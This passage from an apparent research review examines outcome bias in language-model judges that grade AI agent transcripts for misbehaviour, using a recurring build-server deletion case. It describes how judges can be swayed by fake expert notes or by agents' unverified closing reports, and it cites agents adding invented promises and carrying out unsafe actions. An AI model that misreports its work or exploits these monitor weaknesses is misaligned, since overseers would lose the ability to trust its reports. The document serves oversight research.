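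Kneer and Skoczeń's cases and data were online, so the models might have absorbed the human pattern from them without having any general tendency to judge by results. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested this possibility for a different task, deciding whether somebody broke a rule whose wording and purpose conflict. They wrote new cases after the models' training data ended and gave both old and new cases to people and to four models. The models followed the human pattern on both sets. People unexpectedly gave slightly less weight to a rule's wording in the new cases, and all four models shifted in the same direction.

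Memorisation therefore explains those results poorly, and it is now a less likely explanation for the results on outcomes, although that study did not vary outcomes. Even after Nunes and colleagues adjusted each model's randomness setting to match the spread of human answers as closely as possible, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o varied only about half as much as people did. In a further experiment, more reasoning effort did not detectably change most reasoning models' answers. So the low variance that inflated the 2023 effect sizes persisted in the next generation of models, and longer reasoning may not change a model's standards.

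### Clinical cases in which the later record is visible

Medical records resemble agent transcripts more than most vignettes do, because evidence arrives over time and a reader of the finished record knows what the doctors learned later. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) cites *Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning* (Matsuura, Kumar, Kadam and Weiss, 2026) among studies showing that access to future information can alter later judgments.

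*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) describes a way to detect when a model uses information from later in a case. The researchers divided hospital cases into checkpoints and asked AI systems what they would do at each one. In one condition, a system received all the objective evidence from the whole case at every checkpoint, including results that did not yet exist. Each item of evidence had a random four-character code, so a system that cited the code of a later test to justify an early decision had plainly relied on hindsight.

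Some systems did rely on future evidence in this way. The count is a lower bound, since a later result can influence a decision without appearing among the stated reasons. The same check would be easy to apply to a judge of the build server case. Each entry in the transcript would need a code. If the judge then cited the colleague's message about the missing results as a reason for calling the deletion careless, the citation would show that it had broken the decision-time standard.

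Removing the outcome from a case description may not remove hindsight if the writer knew the outcome. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) compares models' diagnoses from benchmark case descriptions with their diagnoses from a structured record of what was known when the patient arrived. The four models were each 12.4 to 15.2 percentage points more accurate with the benchmark descriptions. With the history from the hospital's discharge record, the average advantage was 19.8 points. Deleting the names of diagnoses lowered accuracy by three to five points in every version but did not change the gaps.

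The researchers treat these gaps as an upper bound on hindsight, because the text may help in other ways. Still, a doctor who knows the diagnosis can hardly avoid choosing details that fit it. A summary of an agent's run could have the same problem. The person or model writing it may know that the folder held a colleague's results, and so mention the folder's owner but leave out the thirty other folders the agent looked at. A raw log is safer in this respect because the software recorded each entry before the loss.

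Ling's own experiments show that important evidence is much easier to recognise afterwards than to look for beforehand. In one condition, a model started with a patient's initial symptoms and requested one piece of evidence at a time. In another, the model saw all the evidence, but not the correct diagnosis, and picked the most useful facts. Each set of facts was then used on its own to make a fresh diagnosis. Across 181 cases, the diagnosis was correct 33.1% of the time after three requests and 73.5% of the time with three facts picked afterwards.

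Some of that gap arose because requests could return nothing new. When the number of facts was equal, accuracy with the picked facts was still 63.0%. In 64.6% of the cases, the model's six requests didn't return the fact it later ranked as most useful. The model could diagnose all of these cases from the full record, so lack of medical knowledge doesn't explain the failures.

This matters for the part of the decision-time standard on what an agent should have found out. Once a judge has read that the results were in the folder, opening the folder looks like the obvious check. The same model, working as the agent, might have had a dozen possible checks to choose from and no particular reason to pick that one. The experiments show that how easily a judge identifies the missing check is a poor guide to how easy it was to think of at the time. They don't measure bias in verdicts, because Ling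 did not ask any model to grade another's requests.

### Harmful side effects and intent

A misbehaviour classifier often has to judge both what an agent meant to do and whether its decision was reasonable. The choice between "misaligned" and "honest error", for example, may depend on whether the agent knowingly pursued or accepted something it should not have. People's judgments of intent depend partly on whether a result is harmful, which psychologists call the side-effect effect.

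The standard demonstration is a 2003 experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe. A company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants profit. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. In a second version, the programme will *help* the environment, and the chairman is just as indifferent. 82% of people said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% said he helped it intentionally.

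Almeida and colleagues gave both versions to their four models. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro always called the harm intentional and the help unintentional. Llama 2 showed the same pattern less strongly. People also show a strong tendency to answer this way, but they are less uniform than the first three models.

Philosophers disagree about whether the effect is a bias. Some hold that moral disapproval distorts people's use of a concept that should be morally neutral, while Knobe has argued that the effect is not a distortion. Whether it leads a classifier to make errors depends largely on the definition the classifier applies. If the rubric counts an agent as misaligned whenever it knowingly accepts serious harm, the chairman's two decisions should get different labels. If the label applies only when the agent aimed at the harm, the models' answers would produce false alarms, because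 the chairman aimed only at profit in both versions.

The chairman hears a different forecast in each story, so the two stories are not an outcome-swapped pair, and the experiment doesn't show that an *unforeseen* loss makes a model see bad intent. The nearest equivalent on the build server is an agent that writes in its reasoning that the folder may contain somebody's work, but that its task is to free space. A judge might call the resulting loss intentional. If the agent had instead written that deleting the folder might speed up a colleague's searches, the same judge would probably not say that the agent intended to help.

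Hindsight bias could connect this effect to outcomes. A judge that reads about the loss may first overestimate how clearly the agent foresaw it, and then conclude that the agent intended the harm. It would then mistake an honest error for misalignment. Experiments give some support for each step, but these studies did not test whether models combine them. The first step is less likely when the transcript includes the agent's reasoning.

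### Whether negative wording explains the effect

A bad ending also adds unpleasant text to the prompt. If any unpleasant text makes a model judge more harshly, the experiments on outcomes may have measured a reaction to tone rather than reasoning about results.

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of irrelevant text by placing short stories, such as an account of a foul smell or a pleasant picnic, before moral questions that were otherwise unchanged. On 500 everyday situations, negative stories generally made models more likely to answer "It's wrong". The effect was largest in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, where the probability of that answer rose by more than 20 percentage points compared with no story and by more than 15 compared with a neutral one. In GPT-4.1, the largest model tested, the effect was not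 statistically significant.

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, put the emotional words in the case itself, adding phrases such as "Feeling joy" or "Feeling sadness" to descriptions of what somebody did. On a seven-point scale of acceptability, Qwen-3-8B's ratings rose by 1.21 points on average with positive emotions and fell by 1.15 with negative ones. Ratings from GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash changed much less. Human annotators did not show these systematic shifts, so if tone explains outcome bias in some models, the bias probably has a different cause in people.

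Anger has a less regular effect. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes experiments that steered models towards anger and then asked them to rate blame and punishment in legal cases. Anger tended to raise both ratings when step-by-step thinking was switched on, but the effect shrank, vanished or reversed in some models when it was switched off. A judge that reasons before it answers may therefore be no less affected by an upsetting ending than one that doesn't.

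Tone is thus a plausible explanation for part of the effect in small models, and a weaker one for large models. The experiment in which models saw both endings gives another reason to doubt that tone explains everything. The unpleasant ending was in view for every rating, so a general reaction to unpleasant text would have made a model harsher towards the bad and neutral cases alike. But GPT-4 blamed the person more in the bad case, and Claude 2.1 also gave higher ratings for negligence and recklessness there. To produce those differences, a model must connect a particular ending with a particular decision. This doesn't settle why GPT-4's negligence ratings differed when it saw only one ending, because that difference disappeared once it saw both, which is consistent with either explanation.

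A control condition could separate the explanations more directly. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) uses a suitable design: a model reads an extra passage before a task whose facts and correct answer stay fixed. For the build server, the experimenter could add a version C, in which the user reports that a colleague lost the same results because a disk failed on another machine. The wording would be about as unpleasant as in version B, but the deletion would not have caused the loss. If the judge marked the deletion down equally in B and C, the wording would be the cause, but if it did so only in B, it would be responding to what the deletion caused.

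The result would affect which remedy a developer should choose. Rewriting a loss in neutral language might be enough to correct a reaction to tone, but a judge could still reason backwards from the loss just as easily. Hiding the ending, or having the judge answer from a copy without it (self-blinding), would address both problems.

What an agent says after a loss may also affect the judge's verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) examines how models' verdicts on personal dilemmas change when the narrator's account changes. Adding self-condemning language moved verdicts towards blaming the narrator, and self-justifying language tended to do the same. The researchers suggest that models treat self-criticism as an honest admission and self-justification as suspicious. Saim and Jiang, however, found that the word "remorse" made actions more acceptable to models,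 even though remorse is a negative emotion.

The two findings are compatible if models distinguish between feeling bad about an action and admitting fault for it. Version B of the build-server case could easily contain both, for instance if the agent apologises and writes that it should have checked the folder. One might raise the grade and the other lower it, apart from any effect of the loss itself.

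### Why long transcripts may differ

In most vignettes, the ending is a large share of what the model reads, but in a transcript it may be one line among thousands. Shaw and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that length matters. Their stories averaged 941 characters and had less consistent effects on longer dilemmas, which averaged 2,158 characters, than on everyday situations, which averaged 57. But those stories were irrelevant to the cases being judged. A report of a loss is about the action being graded and often comes last, so a model might give it great weight however long the transcript is.

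A transcript's length could also make the bias worse. Whoever writes a vignette picks the few facts that matter, but a judge reading a transcript has to find them. Fischhoff's readers changed their view of which facts were relevant once they knew the ending, and Ling's models were much better at picking out useful evidence after seeing a whole case. A long file listing contains many more apparent warning signs than a five-sentence case does.

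The task also differs, because Almeida and colleagues asked only for numbers, while a judge of agents usually works from a rubric and may have to give reasons. A rubric that defines careless conduct in terms of specific checks leaves less room for the outcome to affect the judgment than a question about how negligent somebody was. The vignettes also described humans, such as a company chairman, and models may hold an AI agent to a different standard, particularly if the agent is a copy of the judge.

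The direction of the difference is therefore hard to predict. It depends on how a judge reads the rest of the record, which a vignette almost entirely lacks.

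## Experiments with judges that read whole agent transcripts

Only a few experiments have controlled what a judge of full transcripts knows about the outcome. In the most direct one, Yan, Wang and colleagues (*Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, 2026) had the same model grade 1,255 transcripts with and without a statement of how each run had ended.

### Telling the judge how the run ended

Each agent in this study received the code of a Python project with an unfixed bug and had to write a regression test, a short program that fails while the bug is present and passes once the bug is fixed. The agent could read files and try out drafts on the buggy code, but it never saw the fix. The study used 158 such tasks from seven projects.

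The researchers checked every submitted test in two ways. First, they ran it on the buggy code and recorded whether it failed, passed or did not run. A developer could do the same check, and the researchers call its result the terminal status. They then applied the real fix and judged the test good if it passed after the fix, gave the same result when repeated, and still failed after an unrelated change to the code. Neither the agent nor the judge saw the results of this second check, so it serves as a hidden endpoint.

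Of the 1,255 runs, 722 produced a test that failed on the buggy code, and 208 of those tests were good. The other 533 runs could not reach the endpoint, because a test that doesn't fail on the buggy code cannot detect the bug.

The judge, an open model called Qwen3 32B, gave each transcript marks from 1 to 5 for five aspects of the work, such as how well the agent had reproduced the bug. Its instructions asked it to rate the quality of the work, not to predict anything. The AUC of the average mark is the chance that a run with a good test scores higher than a run without one. The researchers repeated the grading under four conditions that differed only in the evidence the judge saw:

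| What the judge saw | AUC | Change from transcript only (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.728 | |
| Transcript and the real fix | 0.744 | +0.016 (−0.012 to +0.043) |
| Transcript with tool outputs removed | 0.718 | −0.010 (−0.070 to +0.050) |
| Transcript and terminal status | 0.831 | +0.103 (+0.061 to +0.149) |

Only the terminal status made a difference distinguishable from zero. A smaller judge that reasoned before grading improved by 0.071 when given the status. Judges are commonly given similar information. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of contextual safety in enterprise agents, the judge receives the results of automatic checks as "facts it may not contradict".

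Yan and colleagues had expected disclosing the real fix to be more dangerous, since a judge could compare the test with it, but it made little difference to this judge. The effect of removing tool outputs is less clear, because its interval includes a moderate loss. The judge may also have believed the agent's own account of its work, which stayed in the transcript. A judge with 14 billion parameters did get worse by 0.047 without the tool outputs.

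### Whether the higher AUC is a bias

Yan and colleagues argue that knowing the result contaminates a process score. To test this, they built a statistical model that predicts the hidden endpoint from the run's terminal status and cost, then added the judge's score as an input. The score from the judge that knew the status raised the model's AUC by 0.056. The researchers reason that genuine information about the status could not improve the prediction again, because the model already had it. They conclude that the judge had re-encoded the status in a form that the model could use and that looks like insight into the process.

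This argument is incomplete because the informed mark reflects the transcript as well as the status. The mark the judge gave without knowing the status had already added 0.050 to the same model. An informed mark should therefore add about 0.05 even if the status contributes nothing new.

The researchers' own check supports the same conclusion. They also gave the model the uninformed mark and let that mark's weight depend on the result. The informed mark then added between −0.005 and +0.027, a range that includes zero. They therefore base their claim only on the rise from 0.728 to 0.831.

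Judging by the published counts, even this rise may not require any change in how the judge viewed the work. Suppose we rank the runs by their uninformed marks, then move the 533 runs without a failing test to the bottom. Every good test now outranks those runs, which make up 51% of the 1,047 that missed the endpoint. The marks then matter only for ranking the good tests against the other 514. Among tests that failed on the buggy code, 42.0% of those with marks above the median were good, compared with 17.2% of the rest, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.65. The overall AUC is then 0.51 + 0.49 × 0.65, or 0.83, almost exactly the informed judge's AUC.

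The experiment therefore gives good evidence that knowing the outcome affects a judge's "process" score. When a report lists outcome and process side by side, a run marked "test failed to run" and "poor process" appears to have two separate problems, but the poor process score may partly reflect the outcome.

The verdicts did not necessarily become unfair. The disclosed status was always true and closely related to the endpoint, so some change was justified under the Bayesian benchmark set out earlier. The agents could also run their drafts before submitting, so an agent that submitted a test that did not run had often missed something it could have found out, which is a fault under the decision-time standard.

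AUC also depends only on the order of the marks. It would be the same whether a known failure lowered a run's mark by a tenth of a point or by two points, as long as the order did not change. Detecting outcome bias would require knowing how much the marks differ between equally careful runs that ended differently.

The judges in the study seemed to learn little from the agents' steps, which is a reason to suspect that judges rely on results when they have them. Four smaller judges added nothing distinguishable from zero to a model that already included the terminal status and the cost. Qwen3 32B added 0.050, but this fell to 0.020 once the model also included eight simple behavioural measures, such as how many files the agent had read. All the main judges and agents came from the Qwen3 family, although a 27B Gemma 3 judge gave a very similar result.

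Whether a judge should know the outcome also depends on what it has to decide. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) asked judges whether an agent had caused harm, which depends largely on the outcome. Two judges used the same model and list of harms, but one read only the transcript and the other could inspect only the files and other data the agent had left behind. Of 127 real harms on which both gave a verdict, the transcript judge caught 76, the state-reading judge caught 99, and together they caught 109.

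The state-reading judge also raised more false alarms, on 14 of 86 harmless runs compared with 6. Human annotators had labelled those runs from the transcripts, so some of the 14 may be harms that the annotators could not see. For the build server, a judge asked whether the deletion destroyed anything should therefore look at the aftermath, but the same evidence could mislead a judge asked whether the agent acted reasonably.

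### Faults that did no damage

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) varied the agent's behaviour and recorded whether the outcome changed. The agent works at a simulated customer-support desk that handles refunds. It must identify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy and confirm that the customer is eligible. It then either refunds the authorised amount or passes the case to a person, and writes a reply.

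A script that follows this procedure perfectly produced the clean runs. Mohammadi created 300 faulty runs of six types, each by making one edit to a clean run, such as deleting the eligibility check, and replaying the result in the simulation. In four of the types, which cover 200 runs, the reply to the customer stayed exactly the same. The case still ended correctly in 125 of these runs, and the customer received the wrong amount in the other 75.

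Each faulty run has a clean original, which makes it possible to calculate *paired discrimination*:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

A judge that flags every run has a perfect detection rate and a Δ of zero. An 8B judge in the study nearly did this, flagging 397 of 400 runs.

The measure also helps avoid mistaking a difference between types of case for an effect of the outcome. A 14B judge that saw only the customer's request and the agent's reply flagged 73% of the 75 runs in which the fault broke the outcome and 43% of the 125 in which it did not. The gap arose because this judge flagged many ordinary refund replies, and all 75 outcome-breaking faults happened to be in refund cases. The replies were identical to those in the clean runs, so the judge could not have known about the fault or the damage, and its Δ was zero in both groups.

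Mohammadi then showed the same model either the reply alone or every step, and asked it either to check each step or to judge only whether the reply resolved the request. When the model saw every step and had to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of 141 clean runs. When it saw every step but had to judge only the reply, it again flagged no clean runs and caught all 75 faults that broke the outcome, but it caught only 63 of the 125 that did not.

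At first sight, this judge excused mistakes that turned out to be harmless. The type of fault explains the gap at least as well:

| Fault | Flagged when the outcome was still correct | Flagged when the outcome was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refund without the eligibility check | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Refund of an unauthorised amount | no such cases | 50 of 50 |
| Policy lookup for an invented product code | 32 of 50 | no such cases |
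| Second order lookup in place of the policy | 6 of 50 | no such cases |

The missing eligibility check is the only fault that occurs with both good and bad outcomes, and the judge caught it every time. The lower detection rate for harmless faults comes entirely from two types, a failed lookup and a redundant one, that never caused a bad outcome in this testbed. A judge might also consider these mistakes minor.

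The judge caught every missing eligibility check even when the refund was correct, so a wrong refund could not have raised the detection rate further. The result therefore does not show that the outcome had no effect. An effect could appear only with a fault that the judge flags some of the time. Even then, it would not necessarily be a bias, because the judge's instructions were to report a fault only if the reply gave it a reason to.

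A judge's verdict depends on what it is asked as well as on the evidence it sees. A judge with the whole transcript may still overlook faulty steps if the prompt asks only about the result. Conversely, when told to check each step, the judge caught only 9 of 50 cases in which the agent had added an invented promise to an otherwise correct reply. In one case, the reply mentioned cancelling a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record, and the judge approved the run with 92% confidence. A judge that learns the outcome from an agent's closing report may therefore not check whether the report is true.

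*Time to REFLECT* (2026) tests nearly the reverse of an outcome-swapped pair. The researchers took transcripts from agents that research a question and write a report, and edited one step to introduce a fault, leaving the surrounding steps and their results unchanged. A judge succeeded if it scored the original higher than the edited copy. Across 14 judges, the best accuracy was 45.7% for reasoning faults and 54.5% for tool-use faults. Ties counted as failures, so these figures do not mean that the judges did worse than guessing, but the judges often failed to distinguish a sound step from a faulty one. If a judge cannot tell a good decision from a bad one, the ending may be the clearest difference it can find between two runs.

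### False verdicts and other agents' opinions

The effect of a *true* result is hard to interpret because the result may be good evidence. Two other experiments avoid this problem by giving judges false or irrelevant context.

*Grounded but Not Immune*, the source of the earlier database migration example, is the larger of the experiments on agent transcripts. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files. Each judge graded a run three times without a note, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added a note attributed to a domain expert who had supposedly pre-screened the run and reached the opposite verdict, and had the judge grade the run three more times. Automatic checks determined the correct verdict.

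*Grounded but Not Immune* reports how many correct verdicts the note overturned:

| Judge | Correct verdicts without the note | Overturned by the note |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 747 | 287 (38%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 691 | 196 (28%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 707 | 169 (24%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 731 | 78 (11%) |

Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without a note, but it was also the most easily misled by one. Both Claude judges changed correct verdicts more often in runs where they took more steps to investigate, while the two open models changed them less often in such runs.

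The researchers used a panel of three models, including Opus 4.7, to classify how the judges went wrong. In 75% of the harmful changes by Opus 4.7 and 67% of those by Sonnet 4.6, the judge gathered much the same evidence as before and reached the right conclusion, then reversed its verdict to agree with the note. Sometimes it did so by interpreting the same fact more harshly. In one task, an agent had to link to a film's cast page, but it named the page in a footnote without giving the address. Without a note, the judge accepted the footnote in all three attempts. With a note that the work was incomplete, it counted the footnote as a failure and rejected the run all three times.

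A loss on the build server could have much the same effect. A judge might see the folder's age of 90 days as adequate evidence in version A and as a flimsy excuse in version B.

Some of the deference may be reasonable, however. The judges had no way to know that the expert was invented, and without a note they were right only 70% to 76% of the time. If a judge is right 75% of the time, an expert is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, the expert is right in three out of four disagreements. But this reasoning does not justify deferring in the database migration, where the judge had counted all 200 rows. If the judge was 99% sure before reading the note, the same calculation gives the expert only about an 8% chance of being right.

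A note about success or failure also differs from news of a loss. The note answers the very question that the judge has to decide, whereas the loss of a colleague's results does not say whether deleting the folder was reasonable. The overall rates are therefore a poor guide to the size of outcome bias, but three more detailed findings are useful for predicting when it might occur:

- Notes that asserted failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes that asserted success in four of the five sets of tasks. In web research, the figures were 53% and 14%. Software repair was the exception, at 21% and 36%. If losses act like notes of failure, outcome bias may hurt agents more often than it helps them.
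- The note had about half as much effect in the middle of the transcript as in the judge's instructions or in a message after the transcript. A loss that appears among the agent's steps may therefore matter less than a separate statement of the result.
- Even a casual remark from somebody who admitted to having "only skimmed" the run overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average, compared with 31% for the expert's note.

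Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, tested a less direct kind of context. A model answered a question, read the opinions of six supposed peers and answered again in one to three sentences. Judges then rated the same final answer from 1 to 5, once on its own and once with the peers' opinions in view, so any systematic difference between the ratings came from the judge.

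The context shifted different judges' ratings in opposite directions. On questions about common misconceptions, Mistral-7B tended to give higher ratings when the context showed that all the peers had been right, and lower ratings when they had all been wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini tended to do the reverse, while Qwen2.5-7B showed almost no pattern. The average effect across these judges could therefore be near zero even though the context affected most of them.

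The researchers also checked whether the judges' ratings measured quality. Known correct answers averaged 3.91 and known wrong ones 2.32. When the judges could see the right answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. Context can influence ratings more when they separate good answers from bad ones only weakly.

The answers were short and factual, and the peers gave their opinions before the final answer, so those opinions were not an outcome. The design is still useful for agent transcripts because it keeps what is judged exactly the same, which comparing faulty and clean runs cannot do.

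### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have given a misbehaviour classifier pairs of full transcripts that differ only in outcome and compared its labels. The closest design is in *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing how well models recognise risk in agent transcripts. One of its prompts generates new versions of a scenario by changing the direct result of an agent's action while keeping all of the agent's steps. A researcher could test for outcome bias by showing these versions to the same judge in separate sessions and comparing its labels for the shared action. The rubric would also have to change, because AURA-Eval defines an unsafe action partly by its contribution to the harm, so a judge could be correct to label the same action differently in a more harmful version.

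An experiment on outcome bias could use a simulated environment with one fact the agent has not seen. On the build server, this would be whether the folder holds the only copy of somebody's results. The researcher would run the agent up to the deletion, then continue the simulation twice, once with each version of the hidden fact. If the agent looked inside the folder before deleting it, the two transcripts would differ before the deletion, and the researcher would have to discard the pair. Mohammadi's testbed uses a similar replay to generate tool results that stay consistent with the agent's actions.

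Each deletion needs four versions of the transcript. One stops at the deletion. Version A continues to a harmless ending, version B to a loss caused by the deletion, and version C to an equally upsetting loss that the deletion did not cause, as described in the previous section. The agent's closing message should be the same in A, B and C, and the user should report what happened in a later message.

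Some evidence suggests that a task's wording affects whether a judge recognises harm. Setia and colleagues had agents run identical commands with identical effects while varying how the task described the work. A judge that read only the transcripts recognised the harm in 4 of 6 runs, but in only 1 of 6 when the task also presented the work as authorised. With so few runs, the difference could easily be due to chance.

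The deletions should also range from careful to careless, as sorted in advance by reviewers who see only the transcript up to the deletion. Borderline cases are the most useful, because a judge that already flags a deletion every time can't flag it more often after a loss. The clearly careful and careless cases show how much the decision itself changes the flag rate, which can be compared with the effect of a loss. If carelessness raises the rate by 60 percentage points and a loss raises it by 5, the judge responds mostly to the decision. If the two effects are similar, its labels depend as much on luck as on conduct.

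The judge should answer three questions: how to label the decision, how likely a loss was at the time, and how much harm the run did. The last question lets it record the damage without changing the label. If the labels are "acceptable", "honest error" and "misaligned", a change from "acceptable" to "honest error" would mean that the judge called a reasonable decision a mistake because of the loss. A change from "honest error" to "misaligned" would be more serious, because the ending is not evidence of what the agent intended. In half of the pairs, the prompt should include the true odds of a loss, which removes most of the legitimate reasons for changing the label.

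The comparison between versions would then distinguish several explanations:

| Change in how often the judge flags the same deletion | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| Higher in B than in the version that stops at the deletion, with no change in A or C | The loss counts against the decision |
| Higher in both B and C | The judge reacts to unpleasant wording |
| Lower in A than in the version that stops at the deletion | A harmless ending excuses the decision |
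| Higher in B only when the prompt does not state the odds | The judge revises its estimate of the risk, which may be partly fair |
| Higher in B only when the deletion was careless | The judge penalises an existing fault more heavily after harm |

The number of pairs needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose that in 10% of pairs the judge accepts the deletion in version A but flags it in the version with the loss, and in 2% it does the reverse. By a standard calculation for paired yes-or-no answers, the experiment needs about 145 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the figures are 4% and 1%, it needs about 435.

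The pairs also have to differ from one another. Mohammadi's 50 invented promises were built from only four different sentences. The judge caught one of these all 8 times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 attempts combined. A hundred versions of the build server story might similarly show only how a judge reacts to that story.

Experiments need a separate control for random variation between runs. When Mohammadi repeated the reply-only test two months later with a newer version of the software that runs the model, the judge gave the same verdict on only 289 of 400 runs. Its instructions and the transcripts were the same except for an added output field that did not affect its decisions. A researcher should therefore have the judge grade all versions in one session and grade version A twice, to measure how often the label changes when nothing else does. The results of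 Guerra and colleagues are a reason to report each judge separately.

The researcher could use the same materials to test whether longer transcripts weaken or strengthen the effect. They would add the same harmless steps and longer file listings to every version before the deletion, then check whether the gap between A and B shrinks or grows.

Researchers could run a partial version of this experiment with less work by using the 1,255 transcripts that Yan and colleagues have released. They could tell the judge in one session that the submitted test had failed on the buggy code as intended, and in another that it had not run at all, then compare the marks for the same transcript. Many agents ran their drafts, so a false statement would often contradict the transcript. The experiment would therefore work best on runs in which the agent never tried out the version it submitted. Submitting an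 untried test is itself questionable, so the experiment would measure how the reported outcome affects a judge's marks for careless agents, but not for agents that did everything right.

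## What graders in use are shown and told about outcomes

Several research groups have published the prompts or rubrics of the judges they run on agent transcripts. These show how much of the ending a judge sees, what its designers tell it to do with that ending, and which label follows. They differ most in whether a bad action counts as soon as the agent attempts it, only once it takes effect, or only once it causes harm.

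### Attempts, completed actions and harm

*JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (Wang and Gao, 2026) compared five judges on 5,219 transcripts from four collections. Four of the judges were language models that explain their verdicts, and the fifth, JEV, returns only scores and choices with probabilities. Each judge gave a risk score from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as unsafe.

Following the prompt, each language model judges whether the agent stayed within what the user authorised and, separately, whether its behaviour was unsafe in itself. It also records how far the risky action got: none, exposed, adopted, attempted or realized. An agent that reads a malicious instruction on a web page and promptly refuses it counts only as exposed. An unauthorised call that fails still counts as attempted, but an authorised call that fails is not unsafe. Precautions taken only after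 the unsafe action may reduce the damage, but the attempt still counts.

Outcomes do matter at the top of the scale. A 4 means unauthorised or intrinsically unsafe behaviour with material risk, and a 5 means "severe, deliberate, repeated, or realized harm". If the agent was already at fault, the difference between a 4 and a 5 is ordinary severity weighting and cannot change the unsafe label. The wording is more of a problem when the agent did nothing wrong. In version B of the build-server case, a judge that considers the deletion authorised and reasonable should give a 1 or 2, but the lost results are also realized harm, which fits the literal definition of a 5. The prompt limits when a serious finding can force a score of 4 or more; for example, the judge must have directly observed a risky action or a critical omission. Outside that rule, the judge has discretion over how to score the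 whole transcript. JEV received the same five definitions but not the rules on attempts and late precautions.

*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies whether harmless written instructions for common tasks make agents more likely to carry out harmful requests. A run is unsafe if at least one executed action violates the benchmark's safety criteria, and actions blocked by a guard do not count. When automatic checks cannot decide, a judge reads the request, the visible history, the tool arguments and a description of the task's risks. The judge does not see the agent's hidden reasoning. It is also, sensibly, not told whether the agent had the extra instructions, but it can still see the results of the agent's actions.

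This rule suits a study of what agents do to their surroundings, but the resulting figure reflects the agent and its safeguards together. On one benchmark, adding a guard reduced an agent's unsafe runs from 30.7% to 6.9%, with the same model and instructions.

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) judges each action against the policy and the state of the environment at the moment the agent took it. The benchmark's runs average 14.7 turns, and permission can expire or circumstances can change partway through. Software records the environment before and after each step, and a verified change takes precedence over anything the agent wrote about it. If a tool failure prevents a conclusive result, the run is labeled "indeterminate".

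Such a rule excludes later events, but it is not quite the decision-time standard, because the state of the environment can include facts the agent could not see. Suppose the build server had a policy against deleting the only copy of a file. The deletion in version B would have violated that policy immediately, even if no reasonable check would have shown that the file was the only copy. "Unsafe" would then correctly describe the deletion, but it would be a poor grade for the agent's decision.

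The judge prompt from Nöther and colleagues addresses outcome bias most directly. Besides the line about lucky outcomes quoted earlier, it includes the instruction "An unlucky outcome does not condemn a sound process." A grade of 2 also covers harm that the agent avoided only through factors outside its control. However, the prompt's list of biases covers outcome bias in only one direction. The list warns against calling a run safe just because nothing bad happened, but not against calling a run unsafe because something did. "Caused data loss" is also a marker for a grade of 2, with no exception for careful agents.

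The table applies the four sets of rules to the build server. In the first two cases, the server's policy forbids deleting folders labelled "do not delete", and the agent ignores the label. In the third, the agent breaks no rule and makes every reasonable check.

| Rules | Label ignored, but a tool failure stops the deletion | Label ignored, nobody needed the folder | Every check made, results lost |
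|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Gao | Unsafe, as an attempt | Unsafe | 1 or 2 for the conduct, 5 for realized harm |
| Zhang and colleagues | Not counted | Counted | Not counted |
| Asif and colleagues | Indeterminate | Unsafe | Safe |
| Nöther and colleagues | May get a 2, but not counted | 2 or 3, counted | 5 for the process, 2 for data loss |

Under all four sets of rules, an agent that completes a reckless deletion is at fault even if the deletion did no harm. The rules differ on failed attempts, which is a legitimate choice about what to measure. The last column is more worrying because two of the rubrics each have one passage under which the careful agent is cleared and another under which it is at fault. A judge biased by the loss could therefore find the agent at fault without breaking either rubric.

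### Judges that never see the result

A designer can also avoid the problem by leaving the result out of the judge's input. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents playing 24 games that mix cooperation with competition. A judge model scores the reason an agent gives for each move, for instance on whether it considers future consequences. The judge receives that reason along with the current game state, the history so far and the information observable at the time. Separate code scores the agent's actions and payoffs without a language model.

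The code sometimes removes luck as well. In a simplified poker game, one of its measures is the expected value of the agent's play, which does not depend on which cards turned up. By default, though, the overall score for a game weights behaviour, reasoning and communication equally, so anyone interested in the quality of decisions has to look at the reasoning score separately. That score depends on what the agent says about its thinking, and an agent that gives no readable reason scores zero even if it played well.

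The guard that Zhang and colleagues tested cannot see the result of a tool call because it judges each call before it runs. It reads the request, up to 20 earlier steps, the proposed call and notes on the tool's likely effects, then allows or blocks the call. The guard also lowered success on harmless tasks by 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points for agents with the extra instructions.

A developer who uses both a guard and a later judge could compare their verdicts on the same calls. If the same model, applying the same criteria, often allows deletions beforehand and condemns them afterwards, something later in the transcript has changed the verdict. That could be the outcome or later conduct such as a cover-up, so someone would have to read the cases where the verdicts differ.

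### Laboratories' behavioural audits

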